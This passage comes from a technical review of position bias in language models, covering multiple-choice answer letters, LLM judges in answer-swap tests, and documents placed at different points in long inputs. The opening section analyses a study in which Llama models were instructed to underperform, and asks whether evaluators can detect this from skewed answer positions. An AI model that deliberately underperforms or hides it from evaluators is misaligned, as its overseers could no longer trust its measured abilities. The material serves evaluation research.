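These figures alone can't show how much of the 72.1% comes from knowledge, since Llama often chose E anyway. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* gives a way to test whether content affects a model's choices. If it doesn't, the model's accuracy with the correct answer in a given position equals the share of all its answers that it puts there. Those shares add up to 100%, so the accuracies must too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered legal questions it could not see, its accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the correct answer at A to 65.0% with it at D. The four accuracies added up to 143%, well above the 100% that position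 alone would produce.

Llama's accuracies at just four of the ten slots, E, F, G and A, add up to 143.7%. Each question had only one rotation, so each slot's accuracy comes from a different set of questions, but the sets are comparable because the rotations were random.

The same point is clearer when we compare how often Llama chose a slot with and without the correct answer in it. Llama chose E on 49.9% of all questions and on 72.1% of those where E held the correct answer. E held the correct answer on about a tenth of the questions, so Llama chose it on (49.9 − 0.1 × 72.1) / 0.9, or about 47%, of the rest.

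| Slot | Chosen when it held the correct answer | Chosen when it held a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| E | 72.1% | 47% |
| F | 33.3% | 16% |
| G | 34.0% | 10% |

Llama was more likely to choose each of these slots when the slot held the correct answer. A model avoiding correct answers would show the opposite, with a lower figure in the middle column. Llama rarely chose A at all, so its rate of only 4.3% when the correct answer was there doesn't suggest avoidance. The seven letters outside E, F and G averaged 2.8% of its answers each. Llama therefore scored low because it favoured a few slots, though the correct answer still had some influence on its choices.

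*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) gives further evidence of that pull. Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B on the same questions in their original order under several instructions. When told to underperform, the model again put about half its answers (49.6%) on E. Yet it was more likely to be right on the questions it had answered correctly when honest, and the correlation between a question's difficulty and a correct answer was −0.37.

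Another instruction in that study required two steps of reasoning and produced something much closer to a pure position strategy. Llama chose option I on 99.9% of the questions, and its accuracy was 9.9%, almost exactly chance. The correlation with difficulty was close to zero, at 0.07. Entropy alone would not show whether a model still uses any of the content.

### Checking the reported distances

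The follow-up also compares distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q) / 2, it is

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m).

Cacioli reports 0.027 between the original and rotated orders, and 0.386 between honest and underperforming answers. The first value can't be a divergence if the total variation distance of 0.025 is right. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) proves that the divergence is at most ln 2 times the total variation distance. Here the limit is 0.693 × 0.025 = 0.017 with natural logarithms, or 0.025 with base-2 logarithms.

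The reported numbers are probably square roots. The "jensenshannon" function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Cacioli's third study reports a value of 0.140 between honest and underperforming answers from the same model. Its square root is 0.374, close to the follow-up's 0.386. The published letter shares also support this explanation. If we treat Llama's honest answers as evenly spread, the shares give a divergence of about 0.16, whose square root is about 0.40.

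Cacioli writes that the instruction changed the distribution about 14 times as much as rotation did, which is the ratio of the two distances. If those distances are square roots of divergences, the ratio of the divergences is about 200. The conclusion is the same with either measure, but a reader comparing values across the studies would need to convert them to the same measure first.

### Differences between the studies

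The size of the preference is less certain than its presence. When told to underperform, Llama put 31.8% of its answers on E in the pilot and 51.2% in the follow-up's original order. Its accuracy was also higher in the pilot, at about 26% rather than 21.7%. The questions, the model and the method of choosing the most probable answer were the same, so something else in the setup must have differed. A small change in the prompt could explain the differences, but the cause is unknown.

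Phi's preference changed even more. In the pilot, it favoured J, choosing it for 18.8% of answers when honest and 28.9% when told to underperform. In the follow-up, after rotation, the letter it chose most often when told to underperform was D. The J preference was already gone in the original order, so rotation can't be the reason. Phi's normalised entropy in that order was 0.983, but it can't exceed 0.94 if 28.9% of answers are J, even with the rest spread evenly. Cacioli treats the failure to reproduce the J preference as a reason to replicate such results.

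Even closely related models favour different positions. When told to underperform, Llama-3.1-8B chose G 64.3% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a surplus of E to detect underperformance in other models. Cacioli suggests watching for a fall in entropy instead, but only one of the follow-up's three models showed it, under a very explicit instruction. A more capable model might avoid right answers without favouring any position.

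The rotations also leave open whether Llama favoured the letter E or the fifth place in the list, because E always labelled the fifth place. One hint comes from the third study, where Llama-3-8B answered E every time it was asked for a random letter without a question. That prompt had no fifth option, so the preference was for the letter. But Llama-3.1-8B also answered E every time, yet chose G when told to underperform on real questions, so a model's default letter doesn't reliably predict where its answers will concentrate. Assigning the letters to different places, as in the designs of the previous section, would test the two explanations directly.

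## Comparing two items in both orders

AI judges often compare just two answers, so an experimenter can test every order with two prompts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) was an early paper to use the swap test on such judges. It reported how often each judge kept its verdict when the answers changed places, and found that most judges favoured the first slot when their verdict changed.

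### What can happen in a swap

Call the answers X and Y. The judge sees X first in one prompt and Y first in the other.

| Choice with X first | Choice with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First slot | Second slot | X both times |
| Second slot | First slot | Y both times |
| First slot | First slot | First slot both times |
| Second slot | Second slot | Second slot both times |
| Tie | Tie | Tie both times |
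| Tie in one order | A winner in the other | Neither content nor slot stays the same |

A tie in only one order is hard to classify. *OSCAR* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each slot. A judge that picks the first slot in one order and declares a tie in the other therefore gives that slot an average score of 0.75, halfway between no preference (0.5) and picking it both times (1). The experimenter also has to record the displayed order, because relabelling every winner as "A" would erase the position preference.

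*BayesJudge* (2026) gives counts for three judges that compared summaries. They cover only the pairs on which the verdict changed.

| Judge | Changed verdicts | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders, it chose the second in 794 of 795 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much weaker lean, with a split of 68 to 38 over 106 pairs, which might be chance. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to a software package, checks this with an exact test on the two slot counts. If DeepSeek had no lean and the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 200 tests. The guide warns that a non-significant result doesn't show that a lean is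 absent.

### Separating slot from content

Suppose a judge picks the first slot with probability 0.9 when the better answer is there, and with probability 0.6 when the better answer is second. The content affects the judge's choice, because the probability of picking the first slot falls when the better answer moves. An experimenter who records only the more probable choice would miss this effect, because that choice is the first slot in both orders.

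To measure both effects, we convert the probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of picking the first slot divided by the chance of picking the second:

ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

In the score model described earlier, the slot preference b favours the first slot in both orders. The content response d favours it in one order and works against it in the other, so

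b + d = 2.20 and b − d = 0.41.

Half the sum gives a slot preference of 1.30, and half the difference gives a content response of 0.90. The better answer loses when it comes second because the slot preference is larger than the content response. This judge would pick the first slot 79% of the time if the two answers were equally good, and the better answer 71% of the time if it had no slot preference.

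Averaging the probabilities gives a different figure, 0.65, when the better answer has a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. This average still favours the better answer but understates the judge's preference for it. *DIAL* (2026), which adds a slot term to a standard model for ranking items from paired comparisons, points out that a single score per answer generally can't reproduce such averages. A ranking fitted to them can therefore be distorted.

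If the experimenter has to estimate the probabilities by sampling verdicts, and draws one verdict independently from each order, the model in this example would pick the first slot both times in 54% of pairs, the better answer both times in 36%, the worse answer both times in 6%, and the second slot both times in 4%.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to graded verdicts, which run from +2 (the answer in slot A is much better) to −2 (the answer in slot B is much better). Its judges compared various answers with a fixed reference answer. The DeepSeek judge had an average content score of −0.52, meaning it preferred the reference, and a slot score of −0.33, meaning it leaned towards slot B. The scale's limited range can distort these scores. For example, a judge with a content response of 2 and a slot preference of 1 should give verdicts of 3 and −1 in the two orders,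 but the scale stops at 2. The calculation then gives a content score of 1.5 and a slot score of 0.5, so both effects look smaller than they are.

### Position consistency and preference fairness

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured position bias in 15 judges. The paper defines position consistency as the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, which equals one minus the flip rate. Its preference fairness score runs from −1, if the judge always picks the first slot, to 1, if it always picks the second. A score of 0 means the judge favors neither slot overall.

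Let P be the number of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot both times, and R the number on which it picks the second both times. Shi and colleagues multiply each number by its share of the inconsistent pairs and subtract:

R × R / (P + R) − P × P / (P + R) = R − P.

The fractions cancel because R² − P² = (R − P)(R + P). Rescaling the result to run from −1 to 1 gives (R − P) / n for n pairs. The measure is therefore the difference between two simple shares, R/n and P/n, although Shi and colleagues designed it to improve on them.

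A judge that is consistent on 70 of 100 pairs, and picks the first slot on 20 and the second on 10, has a fairness score of −0.10, the same as a judge that is consistent on 90 pairs and picks the first slot on the other 10. Like the pooled SD, the fairness score combines how often the judge changes its choice with how strongly those changes favor one slot, so it should be reported with the consistency rate. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how judges rate advertising in chatbot answers, reports the share of verdicts that a swap changes, with ties included, and separately estimates how strongly the judge favors one slot.

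### Telling position from chance

Verdicts can also change by chance, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) calculates a limit on how often chance alone can change them. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p in each order, independently, the winner changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The paper's panel of judges changed its winner on 55.4% of pairs, so this kind of chance can't fully explain the changes.

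Content also seems to have influenced the panel's choices. The panel picked the first slot 77.8% of the time. If it had ignored the content and picked slots independently at that rate, the winner would have changed in 0.778² + 0.222² = 65% of pairs, which is higher than the observed figure.

Most judges change far fewer than half their verdicts when the order is reversed, so the experimenter again needs to repeat one order unchanged as a control. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, did this while repeating published political science studies with JEV, a commercial typed decision model. In one study, JEV read pairs of explanations of how interest rates rise and fall and chose the more knowledgeable one. It picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 identical requests. When the explanations swapped places, the winner changed in 8.8% of pairs. Only 1.4% of verdicts changed when the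 order stayed the same, so most of the 8.8% came from the order.

GPT-6 Luna, which Denney and DiGiuseppe also tested, gave a different answer to between 2.9% and 4.7% of identical requests. If a model this inconsistent changed 8.8% of its answers when the order was reversed, chance could account for a third to a half of those changes.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 29 comparisons 50 times each on two small OpenAI judges. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so this figure may include position effects as well as chance.

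High repeatability doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge can favour the same slot every time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of all the judges (0.992) and was among those with the strongest position bias.

### Position matters most in close comparisons

Shi and colleagues found that the quality gap between the answers strongly affected the bias, with judges more consistent when one answer was clearly better. The length of the answers made little difference. But part of the quality result follows from how they measured the gap. They calculated it from the judge's own verdicts, as the distance between an answer's win rate and 50%, and counted each inconsistent pair as a tie. A judge that is inconsistent on 60% of pairs therefore can't have a gap of more than 20 points, however different the answers are.

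The pattern is similar when measured with JEV's probabilities instead of win rates. The table covers the interest-rate pairs for which JEV's result wasn't a tie.

| Probability of the chosen answer | Pairs | Winner changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

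A chosen answer could have a probability below 0.50 because a tie was also an option. Pairs where this happened made up a fifth of the total but accounted for 84% of the changes.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied the uncertainty directly. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One version of the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, and another didn't. They also used two sets of English comparisons: WebGPT, in which people had rated answers to questions, and Winning Arguments, in which one of two replies on an online forum had changed someone's mind. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models when the better answer came first and when it came second.

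| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, first / second | Gemma-3-12B, first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Italian questions with the passage | 94.0% / 84.6% | 91.8% / 90.7% |
| Italian questions without the passage | 66.2% / 28.8% | 69.5% / 66.2% |
| WebGPT | 83.7% / 37.2% | 73.6% / 56.3% |
| Winning Arguments | 41.1% / 75.8% | 30.2% / 82.3% |

If every answer from the model is readable, the difference between the two accuracies equals the preference fairness with its sign reversed. On Winning Arguments, Gemma was 52 points more accurate when the better reply came second, so it must have picked the second slot in both orders on at least 52% of pairs. It still responded to content, because it picked the first reply 30% of the time when that reply was better and 18% when it was worse.

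Removing the passage made Llama's lean much stronger. Formatting may explain part of the change, since 2,026 of Llama's replies were unreadable when the correct answer came second, compared with 507 when it came first. Without the passage, Gemma's accuracy fell by more than 20 points, but the difference between the two orders grew only from about 1 point to 3. Uncertainty therefore doesn't always produce a strong net lean.

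Labruna and colleagues also tested pairs of irrelevant answers. Gemma's reported accuracy rose from 41.1% to 59.0% when the answer labelled as correct moved from the first slot to the second. Because neither answer was actually correct, this means only that Gemma picked the second slot about 59% of the time in both orders.

### The lean changes with the task

JEV's lean towards one slot changed with the question, which shouldn't happen if a judge has one fixed slot preference. In the second survey study that Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated, people had predicted what would happen if the US government didn't raise its debt ceiling, and JEV chose the more uncertain of two predictions. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs, almost the same as the 8.8% for interest rates. But on the probability scale, JEV leaned towards the second slot by 0.036 for interest rates and towards the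 first slot by only 0.003 for the debt ceiling.

The order therefore affected about as many choices in both studies, but in the debt-ceiling study the changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. This is evidence against JEV applying a single prior to every question. The test can't separate the effect of the text's position from that of the option's position, because "first" always came before "second" in the list of allowed answers. The practical effect was small, since JEV compared each explanation with about 20 others and the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

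The models in the Italian study also favoured different positions on different datasets. Llama favoured the first answer on WebGPT and the second on Winning Arguments. All five models did better on Winning Arguments when the more persuasive reply came second, perhaps because strong replies in online debates often follow weaker ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the older judges that Shi and colleagues tested, had a fairness score of 0.01 on one benchmark and 0.22 on another.

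Even the wording of the prompt can change how strongly a model prefers one position. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave a small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b, two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". Swapping the order alone would not have separated the model's response to the source from its preference for a word. Fitch therefore used four prompts for each of 13 word pairs, changing both the order of the documents and which document recommended which word. The model preferred the first document in all ten prompt formats, but the strength of that preference ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds. With everything else equal, the model would pick the first document's word 54% of the time in the format with the weakest preference and 71% in the format with the strongest.

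### Order effects in stronger models

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on a harder task. They took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and used a language model to insert one flaw into a copy of each. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. The tested models had to choose the sounder design from each of 1,858 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.

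The paper reports accuracy averaged over the two orders and the share of pairs a model got right in both orders. A model that always picks the first slot would score 50% on the average and 0% on the stricter measure. A pair that a model gets right in only one order counts as half on the average and zero on the stricter measure, so doubling the difference between the two scores gives the share of pairs on which the model chose a different item when the order was swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% and 43%, so its choice changed on about 46% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs, and its choice changed on about 16% to 20%.

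These shares probably overstate how often order matters. The researchers had removed pairs that several models solved in both orders, which left a higher proportion of close cases. They also ran most models only once in each order, so some of the changes may be due to chance. But chance alone should favor neither order, and when a model was right in only one order, that order usually put the sound design first.

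A model that chooses the first design both times may still have noticed the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues looked at cases where a model chose correctly in only one order, and had another model check its reasoning in that order only. In 92% of these cases, Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. In one example, a model criticised a design in one order for excluding failed runs, then praised it in the other order for the same exclusion. A model can therefore find the flaw and still choose wrongly if the order affects how much weight it gives the flaw.

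Order also had effects that didn't show up in the models' choices. On pairs they got right in both orders, several models reported less confidence and reasoned for longer when the sound design came second. This pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models and also appeared in GPT-5.5. The longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the lower confidence, because these models also reasoned for longer on pairs where their confidence stayed the same.

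Scoring each design separately removes the order, but the models then can't compare the designs directly. On 1,000 of the pairs, every model did worse this way, by 4 to 19 points. Opus 4.6, which had one of the strongest position effects, dropped the least.

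## Moving the relevant document through a long input

A model that answers from documents usually replies in words, so its answer doesn't show which slot it used. To adapt the moving-item test, the experimenter places one document that contains the answer among others that don't (distractors). The experimenter then moves the relevant document from slot to slot and asks the model for an answer and the number of the document it relied on.

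### The answer and the cited number

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked models who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. The input contained several short Wikipedia passages, and only one, from a list of laureates, named the winner, Wilhelm Röntgen. If the model also has to cite a passage, there are four possible results.

| Answer | Cited document | Likely explanation |
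|---|---|---|
| Right | The relevant one | The model found the document, but may have known the answer anyway |
| Right | A distractor | The model knew the answer, or gave the wrong number |
| Wrong | The relevant one | The model found the document and misread it |
| Wrong | A distractor | The distractor misled the model, or the model favours that slot |

Accuracy alone shows where in the input the model can use information. The cited number identifies the document the model gives as its source, which is not always where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation and gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that agrees. The reply looks the same as one whose answer came from the cited document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization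 in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia.

One way to check whether the model's answer depends on the relevant document is to replace Röntgen's name there with another and see whether the answer changes. Moving the document tests only whether the model can locate it. If the document number the model cites changes to match each new position, the model has located the document, even if it didn't need it to answer.

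Byerly and Khashabi (2025), in *Gold Panning*, calculate two rates for each slot. The hit rate is how often the model cites the slot when the relevant document is there, and the false-alarm rate is how often it cites the slot when the document is elsewhere. Subtracting the second from the first is the same comparison that gave 40 points for both Model X and Model Y. A model that always cites the last document has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100% for the last slot, so the difference is zero. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models came close to this in their trials, where they often failed to answer or kept citing the final document whatever the arrangement.

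### Controls

If the input contains only distractors, the model has no correct document to cite, so the document numbers it gives show which positions it prefers. The prompt should allow "none" as a reply, and the experimenter should count those replies separately, because a model that usually answers "none" shows its preference only in the remaining cases.

**Testing the model without any documents** shows which answers it knows from training. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of Liu and colleagues' questions without documents and 88.3% when given only the relevant one. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B could answer 92.2% of questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, without documents, and 49.6% of those from PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. If a model's accuracy on TriviaQA stays the same wherever the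 relevant document is, the model may not need the document.

Subtracting the answers a model gets right without documents doesn't solve this, because distractors can make it get those same questions wrong. With 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy when the relevant document was in the worst position was below the 56.1% it achieved with no documents. A better approach is to report the questions the model gets wrong without documents as a separate group.

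Longer inputs can lower accuracy wherever the relevant text is. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark for search models, points out that if length and position vary together, either could cause a poor result. The experimenter should therefore keep the total length fixed by swapping documents instead of adding them, and cut the documents to similar lengths so that a swap doesn't shift the text between them.

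The question usually comes after the documents, so in an input of fixed length, moving a document away from the start also moves it closer to the question. Separating the effects of these two distances requires inputs of more than one length.

| Place of the relevant document | Documents before it | Documents after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5th of 20 | 4 | 15 |
| 15th of 30 | 14 | 15 |
| 5th of 30 | 4 | 25 |

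The first two rows have the same distance to the question, the first and third have the same distance from the start, and the last two have the same length. Any two rows that match on two of these measures must also match on the third, so the experimenter needs to test several positions at each of several lengths.

**Distractors of equal difficulty.** Cuconasu and colleagues measure how distracting a document is by giving a model only that document and the question, and telling the model to decline if the document doesn't contain the answer. The score is the probability that the model answers anyway. They call a document a weak distractor if it scores below 0.2 and a hard one if above 0.8. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B when given five documents.

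| Distractors | Relevant document 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| One hard, in slot 3 | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| One hard, in slot 5 | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

With weak distractors, moving the relevant document changes accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Adding one hard distractor lowers accuracy by 5 to 8 points. If an experimenter drew new distractors for each position, the effect of a harder set could easily be mistaken for the effect of a worse position. Every version of a question should therefore use the same distractors. Rotating their positions prevents a hard one from always occupying a favoured position.

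### From "Lost in the Middle" to current models

Liu and colleagues established the test in 2023 with 2,655 questions and inputs of 10, 20 or 30 passages. Accuracy was usually highest with the relevant passage at the start or end and lowest with it in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points.

"Lost in the Middle" also tested models on lists of paired random codes, asking for the partner of a given code. No model could know the pairs from training, and no distractor was more plausible than another. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, while several other models did worst when the requested pair was in the middle of the list. These models are obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

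Li and colleagues later repeated the document test with newer models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. For each of 500 questions per language, they gave each model 20 documents and placed the relevant one 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. The table gives the placement range in percentage points for four of their eight models.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
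| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did somewhat better with the document at the start or end. The effect was far smaller than in 2023, but the test was probably easier. For distractors, Liu and colleagues used a search system to find the most relevant passages that didn't contain the answer, while Li and colleagues drew passages at random from the same dataset.

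Some of the random distractors, however, competed with the relevant document. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it reasoned at length before answering. They traced the original errors on 38% of these questions to conflicting information in the documents. Accuracy also varied less across positions when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length.

### Whether a range of two points exceeds chance

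As explained earlier, a placement range is above zero even for a model with no position preference. All five positions use the same questions, so the size of that range depends on how many answers change between right and wrong as the document moves.

Let D be the share of N questions whose result differs between two positions. If position has no effect, changes in either direction are equally likely. The difference in accuracy between two positions then has a standard error of √(D/N), and each single accuracy contributes

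√(D / 2N).

The average range of five such values is 2.33 times this, and the range exceeds 3.86 times this in only 5% of tests. With 500 questions:

| Questions whose result differs between two positions | Average range by chance | Range exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 10% | 2.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 3.3 points | 5.5 points |
| 30% | 4.0 points | 6.7 points |

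GPT-5.2's English range of 2.1 points would be distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 3% of its results differed between two positions. For Qwen3-1.7B's range of 6.8 points, the threshold is about 31%. Li and colleagues don't report how many results differed, but Qwen3-1.7B's range was at least 6.7 points in all four languages, so its position effect is very likely real. GPT-5.2's results are consistent with no effect or with a real effect of a point or two.

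This conclusion depends on pairing. If the five accuracies came from separate sets of questions and were each about 70%, the 5% limit would be 7.9 points, and even 6.8 points would be consistent with chance.

The number of questions is also uncertain. With 500 questions, every accuracy is a multiple of 0.2 points, so every range should be too, but two of the 32 ranges that Li and colleagues report are 2.1. A test of 400 questions would fit the other 30 ranges but not these two. With 400 questions, the ranges expected by chance would be about 12% larger, which would further weaken the case for an effect in GPT-5.2.

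To detect a U shape more sensitively than the range does, the experimenter could decide in advance to subtract the average accuracy at the three inner positions from the average at the two ends. If 10% of results differ between positions, this difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points with 500 questions, so a real U shape of two points would usually be barely detectable. The same U shape would be clear with 2,000 questions.

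### Two models in five languages

Models don't all favour the same end of the input. Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3 8B on 2,000 questions in each of five languages. They placed one relevant text first, in the middle or last among randomly chosen texts, and concluded that Qwen favours late positions and Llama early ones. These are the accuracies with an ordinary prompt:

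| Language | Qwen, first / middle / last | Llama, first / middle / last |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.2 / 94.5 / 95.6% | 95.1 / 94.6 / 93.0% |
| Russian | 93.4 / 94.4 / 93.9% | 90.6 / 88.8 / 86.6% |
| German | 64.4 / 62.8 / 64.9% | 71.9 / 66.8 / 64.6% |
| Hindi | 61.9 / 60.9 / 64.3% | 72.9 / 67.6 / 64.4% |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 / 70.7 / 70.0% | 73.7 / 70.7 / 65.6% |

Llama did better with the text first than last in every language, by 2.1 to 8.5 points. Qwen showed a clear preference for the last position only in Hindi. In English, Russian and German, it did better with the text last by half a point or less, which could easily be chance, and in Vietnamese it did better with the text first.

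The conclusion about Qwen relies partly on two other prompts, which gave every text a relevance score. In one, every text, including the relevant one, had a score of 0, and the instructions told the model to say it had no answer if no score was high enough. A model that followed these instructions would lose accuracy, so the results partly show where a model ignores a misleading score. Llama's accuracy in Hindi under this prompt was 31% with the relevant text first and 4% with it last.

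In the test with weak distractors, Qwen did best with the relevant document in the last slot, which gives some support for a late preference. Llama's preference had the same direction in all five languages, which suggests that it comes mainly from the model rather than the language.

### Position in real searches

A position preference can look larger than it is because search systems usually list the best match first. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web to answer everyday questions. The model cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a list of five results and 42.8% of those that first appeared at the bottom.

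They then found 113 pairs of documents that supported the same fact and had appeared in the same search. They swapped the documents in each pair, kept the rest of the search record unchanged, and had the model write its answer again. Placing a document higher raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.9). In a separate set of 56 pairs, the effect was 0.0 points (interval −5.4 to 5.4).

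The pairs differ from the full set of documents, so we can't subtract 7.9 from 42.3 and attribute the rest to content. But the large gap clearly doesn't measure position preference. Selvam and Ghosh also generated some answers twice from identical input, and the decision to cite a given document changed in 15% of cases. Citation tests therefore need repeated runs as much as multiple-choice tests do.

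Position also had little effect on accuracy when Cuconasu and colleagues used the top five passages from a real search system. They tried the original order, the reverse, a random order, and two orders based on the slots each model had favoured in the controlled test. Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 68.5% and 71.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B between 74.3% and 75.5%. No order was significantly better or worse than a random one.

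Their explanation is that good search systems also rank hard distractors highly, so moving the top results to a favoured position increases the influence of both relevant and misleading passages. This is plausible, but similar average accuracies don't show that individual answers stayed the same. The inputs were also short, with at most ten passages of about 256 tokens each.

### Large drops in longer inputs

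Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, found much larger effects. They placed a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text, and varied the position, length and type of text separately. When the other text was solved maths problems, the accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% with the problem at the end to 8% with it in the middle. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 94% to 0%.

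Newer models did better. GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 stayed within 6 points, although MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 100% to 68%. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle of the input. Each condition had 50 questions, so one question is worth two points, but chance can't explain drops this large.

These experiments moved the question, whereas the document tests move the evidence and leave the question in place. When a prompt contains several unanswered problems, the model has to identify which one to solve, and the last is a natural choice. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought every model's accuracy back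 to within 4 points of its accuracy at the end position.

Much of the drop may therefore come from models solving the wrong problem rather than failing to read the middle. When the surrounding text was unrelated prose, three of the five older models stayed within 4 points at every length. Qwen 2.5 7B still lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens, which is better evidence of a position effect. This result still can't show a U shape, because the researchers didn't test the start of the input.

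The results from short searches and long inputs are therefore compatible. Position can matter little among a few search results but a great deal in a long input with many rival tasks, so a benchmark result from one setting is weak evidence about the other.

### Using a known preference to find a document

Byerly and Khashabi's method, Gold Panning, uses position preference to locate the relevant document. It first measures each slot's hit rate and false-alarm rate on questions with known answers. A slot is most informative when these rates are far apart.

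For a new question, every document starts with a probability of 0.5 of being relevant. The model answers and cites a document, and the method updates each probability with Bayes' rule. If a document had probability b and the model cited it, the new probability is

b × hit rate / [b × hit rate + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate].

If the model didn't cite the document, the same formula applies with each rate replaced by one minus that rate. The method then puts the documents with the greatest uncertainty in the most informative slots and queries the model again.

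Suppose the last slot has a hit rate of 80%, a middle slot has 40%, and both have a false-alarm rate of 2%. If a document starts with a 0.50 probability of being relevant and the model cites it in the last slot, that probability rises to 0.98. If the model doesn't cite it, the probability falls to 0.17 in the last slot but only to 0.38 in the middle slot. An uncited document in the middle slot is therefore still in doubt, so it gets a better slot in the next round.

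Byerly and Khashabi tested this on GPT-4o-mini with 100 questions, each with one relevant fact among many others. With 400 facts, accuracy rose from 57% to 75% over repeated rounds, while random reordering barely helped. With 100 facts, the slots were almost equally informative and the gain was small. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had too little position preference for the method to use.

The method also assumes that the rates measured in advance hold for new questions, which may fail if the position preference changes with the task, as it did for several AI judges. It further assumes that the outcome for one document doesn't depend on the others. That can't be exactly true when the model cites only one document, since citing one rules out citing the others.

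## Separating position from relevance in attention weights

With an open model, an experimenter can record how much attention the model gives each document as it answers. That amount depends on both the document's relevance and its position. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by putting different documents in the same position and the same document in different positions.

### How attention works

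A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its state, and updates that state in a series of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. The token has a query, which works like a search term. Every token it can attend to has a key, which the model compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. A closer match between query and key gives a higher score, and the model turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

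weight on token j = e^(score of j) / Σ e^(score of k), summed over all tokens k it can attend to.

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

Position affects attention weights through the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and through position encoding, which changes the attention scores according to where the tokens are. The most popular encoding, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them.

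### Why the start and the end can get more weight

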